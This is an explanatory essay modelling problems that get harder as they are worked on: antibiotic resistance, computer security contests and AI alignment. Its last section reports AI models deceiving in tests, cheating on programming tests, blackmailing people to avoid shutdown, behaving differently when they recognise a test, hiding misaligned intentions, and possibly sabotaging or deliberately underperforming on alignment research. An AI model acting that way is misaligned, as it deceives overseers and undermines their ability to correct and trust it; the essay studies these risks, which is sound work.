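Figures from November 2026 suggest that losses have continued. WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control reviewed progress towards a targeted 5% cut in resistant infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium. These infections instead rose by an estimated 72% between 2019 and 2025, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026). WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide resisted antibiotics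 in 2023.

New classes are a better guide to the model's λ than new products, because products within a class tend to fail together. Gargate and colleagues count more than 20 new classes between the 1940s and 1960s but only five since 2000. Five in 25 years is a λ of 0.2, though that covers all bacteria together. *The future of antibiotics* (Spellberg, 2014) reports no new class for Gram-negative bacteria in more than 45 years. If λ were 0.02, or one new class every 50 years, and each class lasted ten years, doctors would have no working drug against these bacteria 82% of the time. The actual situation is better, partly because some classes last much longer and chemists keep modifying old drugs to get round resistance.

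### Harder science or less effort?

The number of new drugs each year depends on how much companies spend and how many drugs each dollar produces. A small number could therefore mean that discovery has become harder, or only that companies are spending less.

There is strong evidence that new antibiotics are a poor investment. Gargate and colleagues estimate that developing one costs about $1.2 billion, against sales of about $100 million or less. To be commercially viable, a new antibiotic must earn an estimated $300 million a year, more than the entire $289 million market for drugs against one of the most dangerous groups of resistant bacteria. Eighteen major companies have left the field since the 1990s. Nguyen and colleagues report that estimates of a new antibiotic's net present value range from minus $50 million to $100 million, compared with $700 million to over $1 billion for a typical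 cancer drug.

Difficult science can't explain why some antibiotic companies failed after their drugs had passed trials. Achaogen won American approval for plazomicin in 2018, sold less than $1 million worth and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Tetraphase also won approval in 2018, for eravacycline, after more than a decade of work. Investors had once valued the company at $1.8 billion, but its owners sold it in 2020 after heavy losses.

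Still, discovery does seem to have become harder. Most of the early classes came from screening soil bacteria, which make antibiotics to compete with one another, but that method eventually produced few new ones. Spellberg notes that chemists had already developed more than 140 antibiotics and that the usual searches kept finding the same chemical structures. The discovery of new classes slowed sharply after 1960, decades before most of the company departures that Gargate and colleagues count. Economics alone doesn't easily explain that timing, although investors were also turning to other diseases in the second half of the century.

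Spellberg treats science, economics and regulation as causes that reinforce one another. For example, when companies closed their laboratories, experienced researchers left, which made the remaining problems harder. Gargate and colleagues think the main obstacles are economic. On the evidence here, that is plausible for the recent loss of companies and projects but less plausible for the original slowdown.

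The two explanations have different consequences for a funder. If only effort has fallen, new money should buy about as many drugs per dollar as before, and neglect is a good reason to invest. If researchers have used up the easy discoveries, each doubling of the total work done so far might produce the same number of new drugs. If that number is three, total work would have to double every 15 years to keep the arrival rate λ at 0.2 drugs a year. Under a constant budget, each doubling takes longer than the last, so arrivals slow and the stock of working drugs shrinks. Even a permanent doubling of the budget would raise the stock only temporarily.

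Wear-out also causes part of the economic problem. Resistance shortens the period in which a company can sell its drug, and doctors keep the best new antibiotics in reserve to make them last. Existing drugs reduce sales further. Delafloxacin earned only $11 million in its first year because doctors already had linezolid for the same infections. An extra drug is also worth little in the model when others still work. But the company earns nothing for the protection its drug will offer if those others fail, so the market probably undervalues the drug.

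Britain and Sweden are testing payments that do not depend on how much of a drug doctors use. If these payments brought companies back and new classes of antibiotic followed at the old cost, the economic explanation would be much stronger. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody has yet demonstrated the payments' effect on the pipeline.

### Vaccines and drug combinations

Most vaccines don't wear out this way. Kennedy and Read point out that nearly all human vaccines still protect people decades or even centuries after their introduction, although a virus or bacterium that could evade one would gain a great advantage. They suggest two reasons. A vaccine prepares the body before infection, so the pathogen has little chance to multiply, produce mutants and spread. A vaccine also sets off many defences at once, whereas a drug often blocks a single step in a single process. After a tetanus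 booster, for example, a healthy person's blood contains about 100 different antibodies against the toxin.

Laboratory work supports the second reason. The measles virus can escape a single type of antibody in a dish, but it has never escaped the vaccine. The exceptions also fit the explanation. Vaccines against Marek's disease in chickens prevented illness but let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus overcame two generations of them. The hepatitis B vaccine prevents infection, but its protection depends almost entirely on one site made of nine amino acids, and any one of several mutations is enough to evade it.

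Part of the contrast may be a selection effect. Kennedy and Read acknowledge that vaccine developers may have succeeded mainly against pathogens that change little. Vaccines against HIV and malaria have proved very hard to make, perhaps partly because these pathogens vary a great deal. The same variability would have made a vaccine wear out quickly.

When δ is close to zero, the problem again resembles a fixed target, and one success can be enough. No strain of smallpox ever spread among vaccinated people, and vaccination eradicated the disease. By contrast, manufacturers have to update the influenza vaccine regularly, but the virus would keep changing even if nobody were vaccinated, so the problem gets harder largely regardless of vaccination.

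Drug combinations, like the vaccines, act on more than one target. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million resists the first drug, the same proportion resists the second, and the two kinds of resistance are independent. An infection of ten billion bacteria then contains about 100 resistant to each drug, but the chance that it contains any resistant to both is about one in a million. In the 42-day experiment on *S. aureus*, combinations delayed resistance. They have also improved results for patients with HIV and tuberculosis, largely by preventing resistance from evolving during treatment, though only when patients take all their drugs. The advantage disappears if one mutation protects against both drugs, and shrinks if resistance to one of them is already common.

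Combinations use up the supply of new drugs faster. If researchers find a drug every five years and doctors use them only in pairs, a new treatment arrives every ten years. With δ = 0.1 for single drugs, each pair has to last 20 years on average, twice as long as a drug used alone, to keep the chance of having no treatment at 13.5%. If each pair lasts 40 years on average, the chance falls to 1.8%, the same improvement as doubling the rate of discovery would bring.

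## Opponents who respond: computer security

Improving the security of a computer network may make its attackers work harder, whereas hiring more chemists does not make bacteria evolve faster. When attackers respond this way, the defenders' effort makes their own problem harder. The response elasticity, alpha, measures the strength of this effect.

### A discount on every doubling

Suppose difficulty depends on R, the defenders' total work, so that

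D = D0 × R^alpha,

where D0 is the difficulty they would face at R = 1. They succeed once R is at least D, which is the same as saying that R^(1 − alpha) is at least D0. With a log-uniform prior for D0 and alpha below 1,

chance of success by R = ((1 − alpha) × ln R − ln a) / w

marginal chance = (1 − alpha) / (R × w).

(No published source gives these formulas. They follow from the stated premises, as do the other calculations below that have no named source.)

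The one-over-resources rule still holds, but the returns are smaller. With alpha at 0.5 and the usual range of one to a million researcher-years, each doubling of R adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 5. A thousand researcher-years achieve only what 32 would against opponents who don't respond, so the chance of success is 25% instead of 50%. If a programme has failed after a thousand researcher-years, the next one is a third as likely to bring success as it would be against a fixed target. The figure is a third rather than a half because failure has ruled out fewer of the possible difficulties.

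This discount is usually small compared with the differences in R between problems. Alpha has to reach 0.9 before it cuts the marginal chance tenfold. Even then, seen from the start, a problem that has had 100 researcher-years of work offers ten times the marginal chance of a fixed target that has had 10,000. If alpha is exactly 1, however, difficulty rises as fast as effort and further work adds nothing. If alpha is above 1, defenders make their position worse by trying harder. This might happen if a well-publicised defence attracted attackers who would otherwise have ignored the network.

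Opponents also need time to react. If attackers take a year to match any increase in defence, a defender with an alpha of 1 still gains 5 points from doubling its effort, but only for that year.

Alpha is the product of two effects, and it helps to estimate them separately. The first is how much attackers increase their effort when defenders increase theirs. The second is how much more defence each increase in attack requires. If attackers add 0.8% to their effort for every 1% that defenders add, and each extra 1% of attack requires 0.5% more defence, alpha is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

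### Contests in economics

Economists describe struggles of this kind with contest success functions, which convert the efforts of the rivals into each one's chance of winning. *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of the field, compares their role to that of production functions in the theory of production. Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known one to study people who spend money competing for a prize. If a defender puts in x and an attacker puts in y, its simplest version gives

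defender's chance of winning = x / (x + y)

marginal chance = y / (x + y)².

With y at 100, the marginal chance in Tullock's formula falls 3.3-fold as x grows from 10 to 100, and 30-fold as x grows from 100 to 1,000. The one-over-resources rule predicts a tenfold fall each time. Both give a hundredfold fall over the whole range, but in Tullock's formula most of it comes after the defender has caught up. The rule therefore undervalues growth when the defender is behind and overvalues it when the defender is ahead.

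Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objects that a side which makes no effort in Tullock's contest always loses everything. In reality a conqueror may find it costly to locate and seize all the spoils, even if nobody resists. He proposes a formula that depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

defender's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))),

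where k determines how decisive a lead is. Returns to the defender now rise until the sides are level and fall afterwards. Hirshleifer thinks this fits military experience, in which a force gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. A more general version of Tullock's formula, which raises both efforts to a power m, also has rising returns at first if m is above 1. But the rise always ends before the sides are level. At m = 3 and y = 100, it ends when x is about 79.

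Neither formula was designed for a defender who has little idea how much defence is enough. Suppose the defender wins if x/y reaches some unknown ratio, with a log-uniform prior between one-thousandth and 1,000. Then

defender's chance of winning = ln(1,000 × x/y) / w

marginal chance = 1 / (x × w).

This is the one-over-resources rule again. The attacker's effort, y, affects the chance of winning but drops out of the marginal chance, as a known growth factor did earlier. That holds only if y stays fixed. If y rises in proportion to x^alpha, the marginal chance is again (1 − alpha)/(x × w).

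The table shows how much one more unit of defence adds to the defender's chance of winning when the attacker's effort is fixed at 100 and k is 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer uses.

| Defender's effort | Tullock's ratio form | Hirshleifer's difference form | Unknown required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,264 in a million | 1,036 in a million | 7,238 in a million |
| 50 | 4,444 in a million | 4,200 in a million | 1,448 in a million |
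| 100 | 2,500 in a million | 10,000 in a million | 724 in a million |
| 200 | 1,111 in a million | 707 in a million | 362 in a million |
| 1,000 | 83 in a million | almost 0 | 72 in a million |

Tullock's formula can also be read as a belief about an unknown required ratio, but a much more confident one. It implies an 80% probability that the ratio is between one-ninth and nine, and a 52% probability that it is in a factor-of-ten range centred on 1. Cotton-Barratt's test for deep uncertainty allows at most 30% in such a range. A bank that has fought similar fraudsters for decades might therefore reasonably use Tullock's formula, but people facing a new kind of threat would do better with the rule.

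### How hard attackers push back

Attackers presumably weigh the cost of an attack against what they expect to gain from it. Suppose a successful attack is worth V to them, each unit of effort costs 1, and they choose y after seeing x. In Tullock's simplest contest, their best choice is

y = √(V × x) − x, for x up to V.

If V is 400, the attackers put in 19 against a defence of 1, 75 against a defence of 25, and 100 against a defence of 100. They put in less against stronger defences, dropping to 75 against a defence of 225 and to nothing once the defence reaches 400. The elasticity of their response is near 0.5 for a very weak defence, falls to zero when both sides put in the same amount, and then becomes negative.

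The defender's chance of winning is √(x/V), where x is the size of the defence, so quadrupling the defence doubles the chance. A tenfold increase in x reduces the gain from each further unit of defence by a factor of only 3.2, whereas the one-over-resources rule predicts a factor of ten. Against this opponent, a large defence is a better investment than the rule suggests, because it drives attackers away as well as stopping them.

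The same attackers behave very differently in Hirshleifer's contest. With k at 0.04, his formulas imply that for any x up to about 307, they spend 66 more than the defender and keep a 93% chance of winning, so the defender gains nothing from extra spending. Beyond that, an attack costs more than its expected return, so the attackers give up and the defender is almost certain to win. Upkeep can create a similar threshold.

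It is hard to say which formula better describes computer networks. Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to apply when both sides have full information and fight on uniform ground, and the difference form when there are refuges, imperfect information and fatigue. Information in computer security is often imperfect, which favours the difference form. But a network also faces many attackers with different aims, who would give up at different levels of defence. Averaging over them would turn one large jump into many small ones.

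### What it costs to find another flaw

Attackers often get into computers through flaws in software, so defenders try to find and fix those flaws first. One successful method is fuzzing, in which a testing program feeds a huge number of partly random inputs to software and records which ones make it crash. By 2020 Google had used fuzzing to find about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects.

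Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the number of flaws found grows with the number of machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate the effect of extra machines, they assumed that eight machines would find in one hour a flaw that one machine found in eight. On that assumption, finding the same flaws in half the time takes twice as many machines. Finding new flaws in the same time takes far more machines, since each additional flaw may require doubling their number. In a set of 25 programs with one known flaw each, a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained more than 97% of the variation in the number of flaws found.

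If the number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of the number of machines, the gain from adding one more machine is inversely proportional to the number already running. This is the one-over-resources rule, here based on experiments rather than on ignorance about a single threshold. Böhme and Falk's explanation is that flaws differ enormously in how likely a random input is to reveal them. In one of their simulations, they spread the difficulties of 1,000 flaws evenly over 32 doublings (a log-uniform distribution), and each doubling of machines then finds about 31 more flaws. When a program contains only one flaw, however, the chance of finding it rises almost in proportion to the number of machines until it reaches about 63%, and then levels off.

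The law has exceptions. In tests of the second fuzzer on six programs, returns on three were even worse than the logarithm predicts, measured by the number of inputs that reached new behaviour. On another program, progress sped up unexpectedly partway through a three-month run. The estimates also assume that machines share discoveries instantly, so real returns to adding machines are probably lower.

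One security researcher whom Böhme and Falk quote points out that the difficulty of finding a particular flaw isn't fixed, because better methods can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. Making a fuzzer ten times more efficient is equivalent to doubling the number of machines about 3.3 times. Defenders get the extra finds from that improvement once, and afterwards each new flaw again requires about twice the effort of the last.

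### Does old code get safer?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubts that the effort to find and fix security flaws has had much effect. He could not rule out from his data that people go on finding flaws at a constant rate for long periods, even in a piece of software that nobody adds to. In that case, years of fixing would barely reduce the number left for attackers.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested this claim on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They collected 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and traced each to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already present at the start of that period. Reports of these old flaws fell from 55 in the first seven half-year periods to 32 in the last eight. The improvement was slow, since half of the old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years.

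A logarithmic law with steady searching would produce that split if the code had already been searched for the equivalent of about two and a half years before the study began. This is plausible, because the developers had done a large audit of earlier versions. But many other smooth declines would fit two numbers equally well. Nobody recorded how much effort went into searching, either. Reports would have fallen without the code getting safer if interest in OpenBSD had faded, and the code would have improved more than the reports suggest if more people had been looking.

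In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. They conclude that both became more secure over time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws for its size as OpenBSD, but its flaws survived for less time on average.

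These findings suggest that old code contains a nearly fixed set of flaws, which people slowly exhaust, while new releases keep adding more. In Ozment and Schechter's data, later versions introduced 53 of the 140 flaws. Developers add features whether or not anyone is looking for flaws, so this part of the problem grows independently of the search.

The evidence on how hard flaws are to fix is less clear than the evidence on how hard they are to find. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for diminishing returns in the records of three projects, including 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox. If flaws were becoming harder to fix, each fix should have needed more people, but the number of people contributing fixes at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes. That may mean that returns were not diminishing, or only that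 Mozilla assigned people to fixes as the reports came in.

None of this work measures alpha. Looking for a flaw doesn't make it harder to find, so any response has to come from attackers, who can search for flaws that the defenders have missed.

### When attack and defence grow together

Attackers benefit most from flaws that they have found and the defenders have not. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens to the number of such flaws when both sides put in more effort. In their simplest model, the software contains N flaws and each side finds one per unit of effort, at random and independently of the other side. Then

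expected number of flaws known only to the attacker = y × (N − x) / N,

for x and y up to N. Suppose there are ten flaws and the two sides make equal efforts. The attacker has 1.6 flaws to itself on average when each side puts in 2 units, 2.5 when each puts in 5, and 1.6 again when each puts in 8. At 10 units the defender has found everything and the attacker has none.

More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army can't cover its whole border, so an attacker can concentrate on a weak point, but a large enough army leaves no weak points. They doubt the pattern extends to missile defence, because it is probably impossible to fill the air around a ship with interceptors. In that case, doubling the missiles on both sides would double the number that get through.

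It is misleading to describe the balance between attacker and defender by a fixed ratio, such as an attacker needing to spend three times as much as a defender. In the model with ten flaws, equal spending can leave the attacker with several useful flaws or none, depending on how much both sides spend. Tullock's formula does not capture this, since it gives each side a 50% chance of winning at every level of equal spending.

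The model does assume that every flaw is equally easy to find, which conflicts with Böhme and Falk's results. Suppose instead that difficulties are spread evenly over a very wide logarithmic range, and let c be the number of flaws that one side finds with each doubling of its effort. If the two sides search independently,

expected number of flaws known only to the attacker = c × log2(1 + y/x).

This holds as long as the easiest flaws are well within both sides' reach and the hardest are well beyond it. An attacker who matches the defender's effort finds, on average, c flaws that the defender hasn't found, and one who puts in a hundred times as much effort finds 6.7c. These averages stay the same if both sides increase their effort tenfold. So if attackers always match the defender's increases, more searching does not reduce the number of flaws that only they have found, which is what an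 alpha of 1 means.

Garfinkel and Dafoe report that attackers still gain first and defenders later when searching has diminishing returns. The logarithmic case follows this pattern but adds a very long middle stage in which the attackers' lead stays level. If 1,000 flaws were spread over 32 doublings of effort, equally matched attackers would have about 31 flaws to themselves during this stage. It would end only when defenders began to find the rarest flaws, which would take billions of times the effort needed to find the easiest. If all 1,000 flaws were equally easy to find, the number known only to attackers would peak at 250 and fall to zero once each side had put in 1,000 units of effort. Defenders who hope to find nearly every flaw by searching harder are assuming that flaws are about equally easy to find, unless they can remove whole classes of flaw at once.

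The logarithmic case also shows when the one-over-resources rule applies. If attackers are far ahead and don't react, the defender's marginal return is close to the rule's 1/x. Once the defender is far ahead, each doubling of its effort divides the marginal return by four, because few flaws remain that only attackers know about.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anybody until users install the fix. Shi and colleagues distinguish the date when developers release a fix from the date when a particular user installs it, which may be much later. Suppose that, in the model with ten flaws, users install fixes for only 80% of the flaws the defender finds. If both sides search equally hard, the attacker's average then peaks at 3.1 usable flaws instead of 2.5. It never falls below two afterwards, however hard the defender searches. At that point, helping people install fixes would do more good than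 finding more flaws.

### Longer keys

Encryption shows that a race can also favour the defender. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of binary digits, or bits. If an attacker can do no better than try every possible key, each bit the defender adds doubles the attacker's work. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, a number with 39 digits.

Suppose the defender's computing work grows in proportion to the length of the key. Lengthening the key from 128 bits to 129 then adds 0.8% to the defender's work and doubles the attacker's. If attackers' computing power doubled every two years for a century, adding 50 bits to the 128-bit key would offset the growth and increase the defender's work by 39%. At that rate, a message that must stay secret for 30 years needs 15 extra bits when it is encrypted, since an attacker might store it and wait for faster computers.

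A 1% increase in attackers' computing power requires lengthening a 128-bit key by only about 0.011%. So if attackers increased their computing power in proportion to the defender's spending, alpha would be only about 0.011. Even a much stronger reaction would have little effect. If attackers increased their computing power tenfold whenever the defender doubled its spending, alpha would be about 0.04.

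This advantage covers only the search for the key. A longer key does not help if somebody steals it, finds a mathematical shortcut, or exploits a flaw in the software that uses it. A defender whose key is long enough still has to compete with attackers over software flaws, where no similar advantage exists.

### Better tools without a reaction

Attackers can become more dangerous without reacting to defenders. Suppose their tools double in effectiveness every six months, whatever the defenders do, so y quadruples every year. If the required ratio is unknown and the defender's effort stays the same, the defender's chance of winning falls by 10 percentage points a year. One more unit of defence still adds 1/(x × w) to that chance, whereas it would add almost nothing if attackers reacted with an alpha close to 1.

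Defenders often have access to the same tools. If both sides get each improvement at the same time, the ratio stays the same. If defenders get everything a year late, they stay behind by a factor of four and lose 10 points. Cutting the delay to six months would recover 5 points, as much as doubling the defenders' staff. In Hirshleifer's contest, better tools for both sides would have a larger effect because they magnify any lead. When k is 0.04, a defender with 110 units against an attacker's 100 has a 60% chance of winning, but if both sides' tools were ten times as good, the chance would be 98%.

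Garfinkel and Dafoe apply their model to tools that find flaws automatically, including those based on AI. They treat a better tool as an increase in effort on both sides, so it should help attackers until effort reaches some level and defenders after that. They add that two automated tools may be more likely than two people to find the same flaws, which would help defenders because they would find more of the flaws that attackers find. They therefore consider the short-term effect ambiguous. In the long run, they expect defenders to benefit if the tools can find a large majority of flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

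When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote, people could still regularly find flaws that automated tools missed. Better AI systems would move both sides further along the curve, but which side benefits also depends on how many flaws remain, how much the two sides' discoveries overlap, and how quickly users install fixes. A measured doubling time for AI systems' performance on security tasks is an estimate of how fast tools are improving, not of alpha, because the tools might have improved just as fast if defenders had done nothing.

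Spending figures can be just as misleading, because the same figures can have different explanations. If attackers and defenders both increase their efforts by 10% a year, attackers may be matching the defenders, in which case extra defence achieves little. Or both may be responding to the growing value of what the networks contain, in which case alpha could be zero and extra defence would have its full effect.

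A better test would study defenders who increased their spending for a reason unrelated to attacks. If a new law made hospitals in one country spend more on security, researchers could compare attackers' later efforts there with their efforts against similar hospitals elsewhere. They would have to watch for attackers who moved from one country to the other. Such moves would look like a negative alpha for the protected hospitals, since attackers would put less effort into attacking them as their defences improved. The benefit to hospitals as a whole would be smaller, because some attackers would only have switched to other hospitals.

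## Aligning AI systems that keep getting more capable

Aligning an AI system means getting it to act as its developers and users intend, including in situations they can't check. This can become harder even when no opponent is reacting, because AI companies keep releasing more capable systems, and methods that worked on one system may not be enough for the next.

People who call alignment a moving target for this reason rely on four premises:

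- The effort needed to align a system rises with its capability.
- Capability grows whatever alignment researchers do.
- Results from earlier systems carry over to later ones only in part.
- Better AI does not make alignment work correspondingly cheaper.

Whether the target moves also depends on how the problem is defined. It moves with every release if the problem is to align whatever systems companies are deploying. Aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, has a single unknown difficulty that today's releases don't change. Anyone who cares only about superintelligence can therefore treat the target as fixed at a deadline, as Cotton-Barratt did in a 2015 comparison. But the systems that come before it also have to be safe enough to use, especially because researchers plan to use them for alignment research.

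### Difficulty against productivity

Let C be the capability of the best AI systems, starting at 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough idea of how fast C grows. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A point doesn't correspond to any fixed percentage, so the convention here is that C doubles with every 14 points, and therefore once a year. Another convention would rescale beta and gamma below by the same factor and leave the results unchanged.

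Suppose that

difficulty = D0 × C^beta

work done by one researcher-year = C^gamma.

Beta measures how quickly difficulty rises with capability, and gamma measures how quickly AI tools make researchers more productive. This model has no published source, and its results are worked out here. The model has the same mathematics as a problem whose difficulty and budget both grow exponentially, except that better tools replace the growing budget. The table assumes a constant staff of 100, a beta of 1 and the usual range for D0, from one researcher-year to a million.

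| Gamma | Old results keep their absolute amount | Old results keep their share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chance of success peaks at 29% after 1.4 years | Tends to 36% |
| 0.5 | Peaks at 31% after 2 years | Tends to 41% |
| 1 | Tends to 36% | No ceiling; passes 50% after 10 years |
| 1.5 | No ceiling; passes 50% after 6.8 years | No ceiling; passes 50% after 4.3 years |

If gamma is greater than beta, researchers gain on the target. With gamma at 1.5, the chance of success eventually rises by 2.5 percentage points a year. If gamma is smaller than beta and old results contribute only a fixed absolute amount, the field does best log2(beta/(beta − gamma))/gamma years after the start, then falls behind.

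The two exponents also determine when work is most valuable. If old results keep their share, a researcher-year in year 4 completes four times as much of the problem as one today when gamma is 1.5, but a quarter as much when gamma is 0.5. Later work can't align the systems that come first, however, so a high gamma isn't necessarily a reason to save money for later. With gamma at 1.5 and old results keeping their absolute amount, the chance of success is 32% after one year and 58% after ten, so the early systems are more dangerous.

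In every row of the table, doubling the programme from the start adds the usual 5 percentage points to the chance of success at any given date. Some researchers expect extra effort to help more. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He has argued that international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. In the model, a tenfold increase in work lowers the chance of failure by 17 points, or by 33 if the possible difficulties span three factors of ten instead of six, so Greenblatt may have a narrower range in mind. His figure also assumes political coordination, which could reduce risk in ways other than funding research.

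Losing old results has a fairly small effect when gamma is high, because researchers get so much more done each year that most of the total work is always recent. If half of all past results became useless every year, the chance of success in the gamma = 1.5 case would end up about 4 percentage points lower, but it would still rise by 2.5 points a year.

### Does alignment get harder with capability?

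*How difficult is AI Alignment?* ranks the possible difficulty of alignment on a ten-level scale, according to which techniques would be enough to achieve it. At level 1, AI systems are aligned by default. Human feedback is enough at level 2, and feedback from other AI systems fills the gaps at level 3. From level 4, good behaviour in tests is no longer sufficient evidence of alignment, because a system may have learned to look good to its overseers. The next levels require AI research assistants, then tools for inspecting a system's internal processes, then experiments on dangerous systems. At level 9, researchers would have to abandon deep learning, and at level 10, alignment is impossible.

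These levels are mostly possible values of D. Someone who thinks the world is at level 6 believes alignment is hard, not necessarily that it is getting harder. The exception is level 8, where a system's abilities increase so suddenly that earlier alignment techniques stop working. Researchers therefore could not prepare by experimenting on weaker systems. In the model, nearly all past work would stop counting toward effective effort at once.

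Nate Soares expects a system's capabilities to generalise to new situations much better than its alignment does, an event he calls the sharp left turn. This would break many of the alignment properties the system had before. One reason to expect it is that practical failures, such as a bridge built on bad physics falling down, correct mistaken beliefs but don't correct a goal that differs from what people wanted.

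In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. But he argues that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem, because they can still read what a model has done and see whether it was wrong. Once a system is smarter than its overseers, its work may be too complex to understand and its faults too subtle to catch.

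Misaligned models have also been easy to spot until now, because they often write their bad intentions into their visible reasoning. Hubinger expects this to change, because reinforcement learning selects whatever character performs best. A weak model performs badly when it imitates a superintelligence, but as models improve, training may favour superintelligent characters, including misaligned ones that hide well. He worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which reward acquiring resources and power. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%, and he thinks researchers have not really encountered it yet.

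Some of his evidence is more encouraging. In 2024 he also gave a 5% to 10% chance that scaling up the first stage of training alone, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce catastrophic misalignment. He has since lowered it to between 1% and 5%, because models have grown a great deal without this happening.

Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, makes the best case from experience that alignment is not rapidly getting harder. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike recalls being nervous early in 2025 because reward-based training was being used more heavily. OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in tests, and Claude 3.7 tended to cheat on programming tests. But scores on Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result, then improved with each generation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September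 2025, did much better than the models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved.

Adding some training data, a fairly simple remedy, practically eliminated what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. The behaviour had not returned by the time Leike wrote. Remedies that work on successive models are evidence against the third premise. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, but Leike's team estimated that this explained little of the improvement.

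A rising score shows that alignment research outpaced any increase in the problem's difficulty in 2025. The companies also did more work with better tools that year, so the score could have risen even if the problem got harder. If a company doubled its alignment staff in a year and its tools doubled what each person got done, difficulty could have more than tripled without lowering the score.

Leike and Hubinger disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Both expect the problem to change abruptly when researchers can no longer do this. Beta could therefore be low, or even zero, up to roughly human level and then jump. Measurements on present systems would not reveal this.

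Suppose the model includes such a jump, which multiplies difficulty by an unknown factor between 1 and 1,000, with each doubling equally likely. The chance of success then falls by 25 percentage points on average, but the value of extra work doesn't change for any programme whose effective effort is at least 1,000 researcher-years. For a programme with an effective effort of 100 researcher-years, that value falls by a third. People who disagree about the jump should therefore disagree much more about humanity's prospects than about the value of another researcher.

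Beta may also depend on the method. Hubinger expects overseeing models through their behaviour to become harder, but sees no fundamental reason why inspecting their internal processes must become harder as the models grow. If a new method lowered beta from 1 to 0.5, difficulty after ten years would be 1/32 of what it would otherwise have been. That would raise the chance of success by 25 percentage points, as much as making the whole programme 32 times larger.

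### Aligning only the researcher

Leike argues that people can avoid the hardest part of the problem, aligning a superintelligence themselves, by building a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and aligned enough to be trusted with it. That system could then do the rest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses this plan in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* and, following an earlier essay by Leike, calls such a system an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product".

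Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. It may be much easier. Suppose, for illustration, that an alignment MVP needs a capability of 4, which is two years away, and a superintelligence needs 1,024. With beta at 1, the MVP is 1/256 as difficult, which makes success 40 percentage points more likely for the same amount of work. The target's difficulty is also fixed again, as it is with a deadline, because it depends on a single level of capability.

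The rest of the problem keeps changing, however. The plan assumes that gamma will exceed beta from then on, because AI researchers can be copied and work quickly. But companies could use the same kind of labour to raise C faster, which would leave less time for alignment work at each level of C. Carlsmith worries that this will happen if capability research is automated while safety research still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce.

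He lists many ways for the plan to fail. Research at the level of top human experts might not be enough, however much of it is done, or it might be enough but nobody allows the time or pays for the computing power. The systems might sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. There might also be too few examples of good alignment research to train on, since the field is young.

Carlsmith pays most attention to evaluation. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, they can't train a system to produce it or know whether to trust the results. They can judge the research directly or judge the process that produced it. With a human colleague, they usually have both kinds of evidence, including good reason to think the colleague is trying to be right and not just to please. They have less of this evidence about an AI system.

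Research is easiest to judge when it aims to raise a measured score. Ordinary empirical science, which includes much of alignment research, is harder to judge, but people have a good record of evaluating it. Conceptual work is hardest because people can do little except think about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating the empirical research first and using it to develop better ways of evaluating the conceptual work.

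Leike thinks people will be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, since alignment is their own field. Where the system's judgment is poor, it could try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. He admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of the year. Hubinger supports automating the research but wants people to keep working on the hard problems themselves, because otherwise they won't know what they are automating and can't judge how well the system is doing.

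One plan is for each generation of AI agents to help align the next, all the way up to superintelligence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that this plan could fail even if no system sabotages anything. At each step, somebody has to estimate the probability that the new system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. This involves judgments that people often get wrong and can't easily check, such as how well a test result predicts behaviour outside the test.

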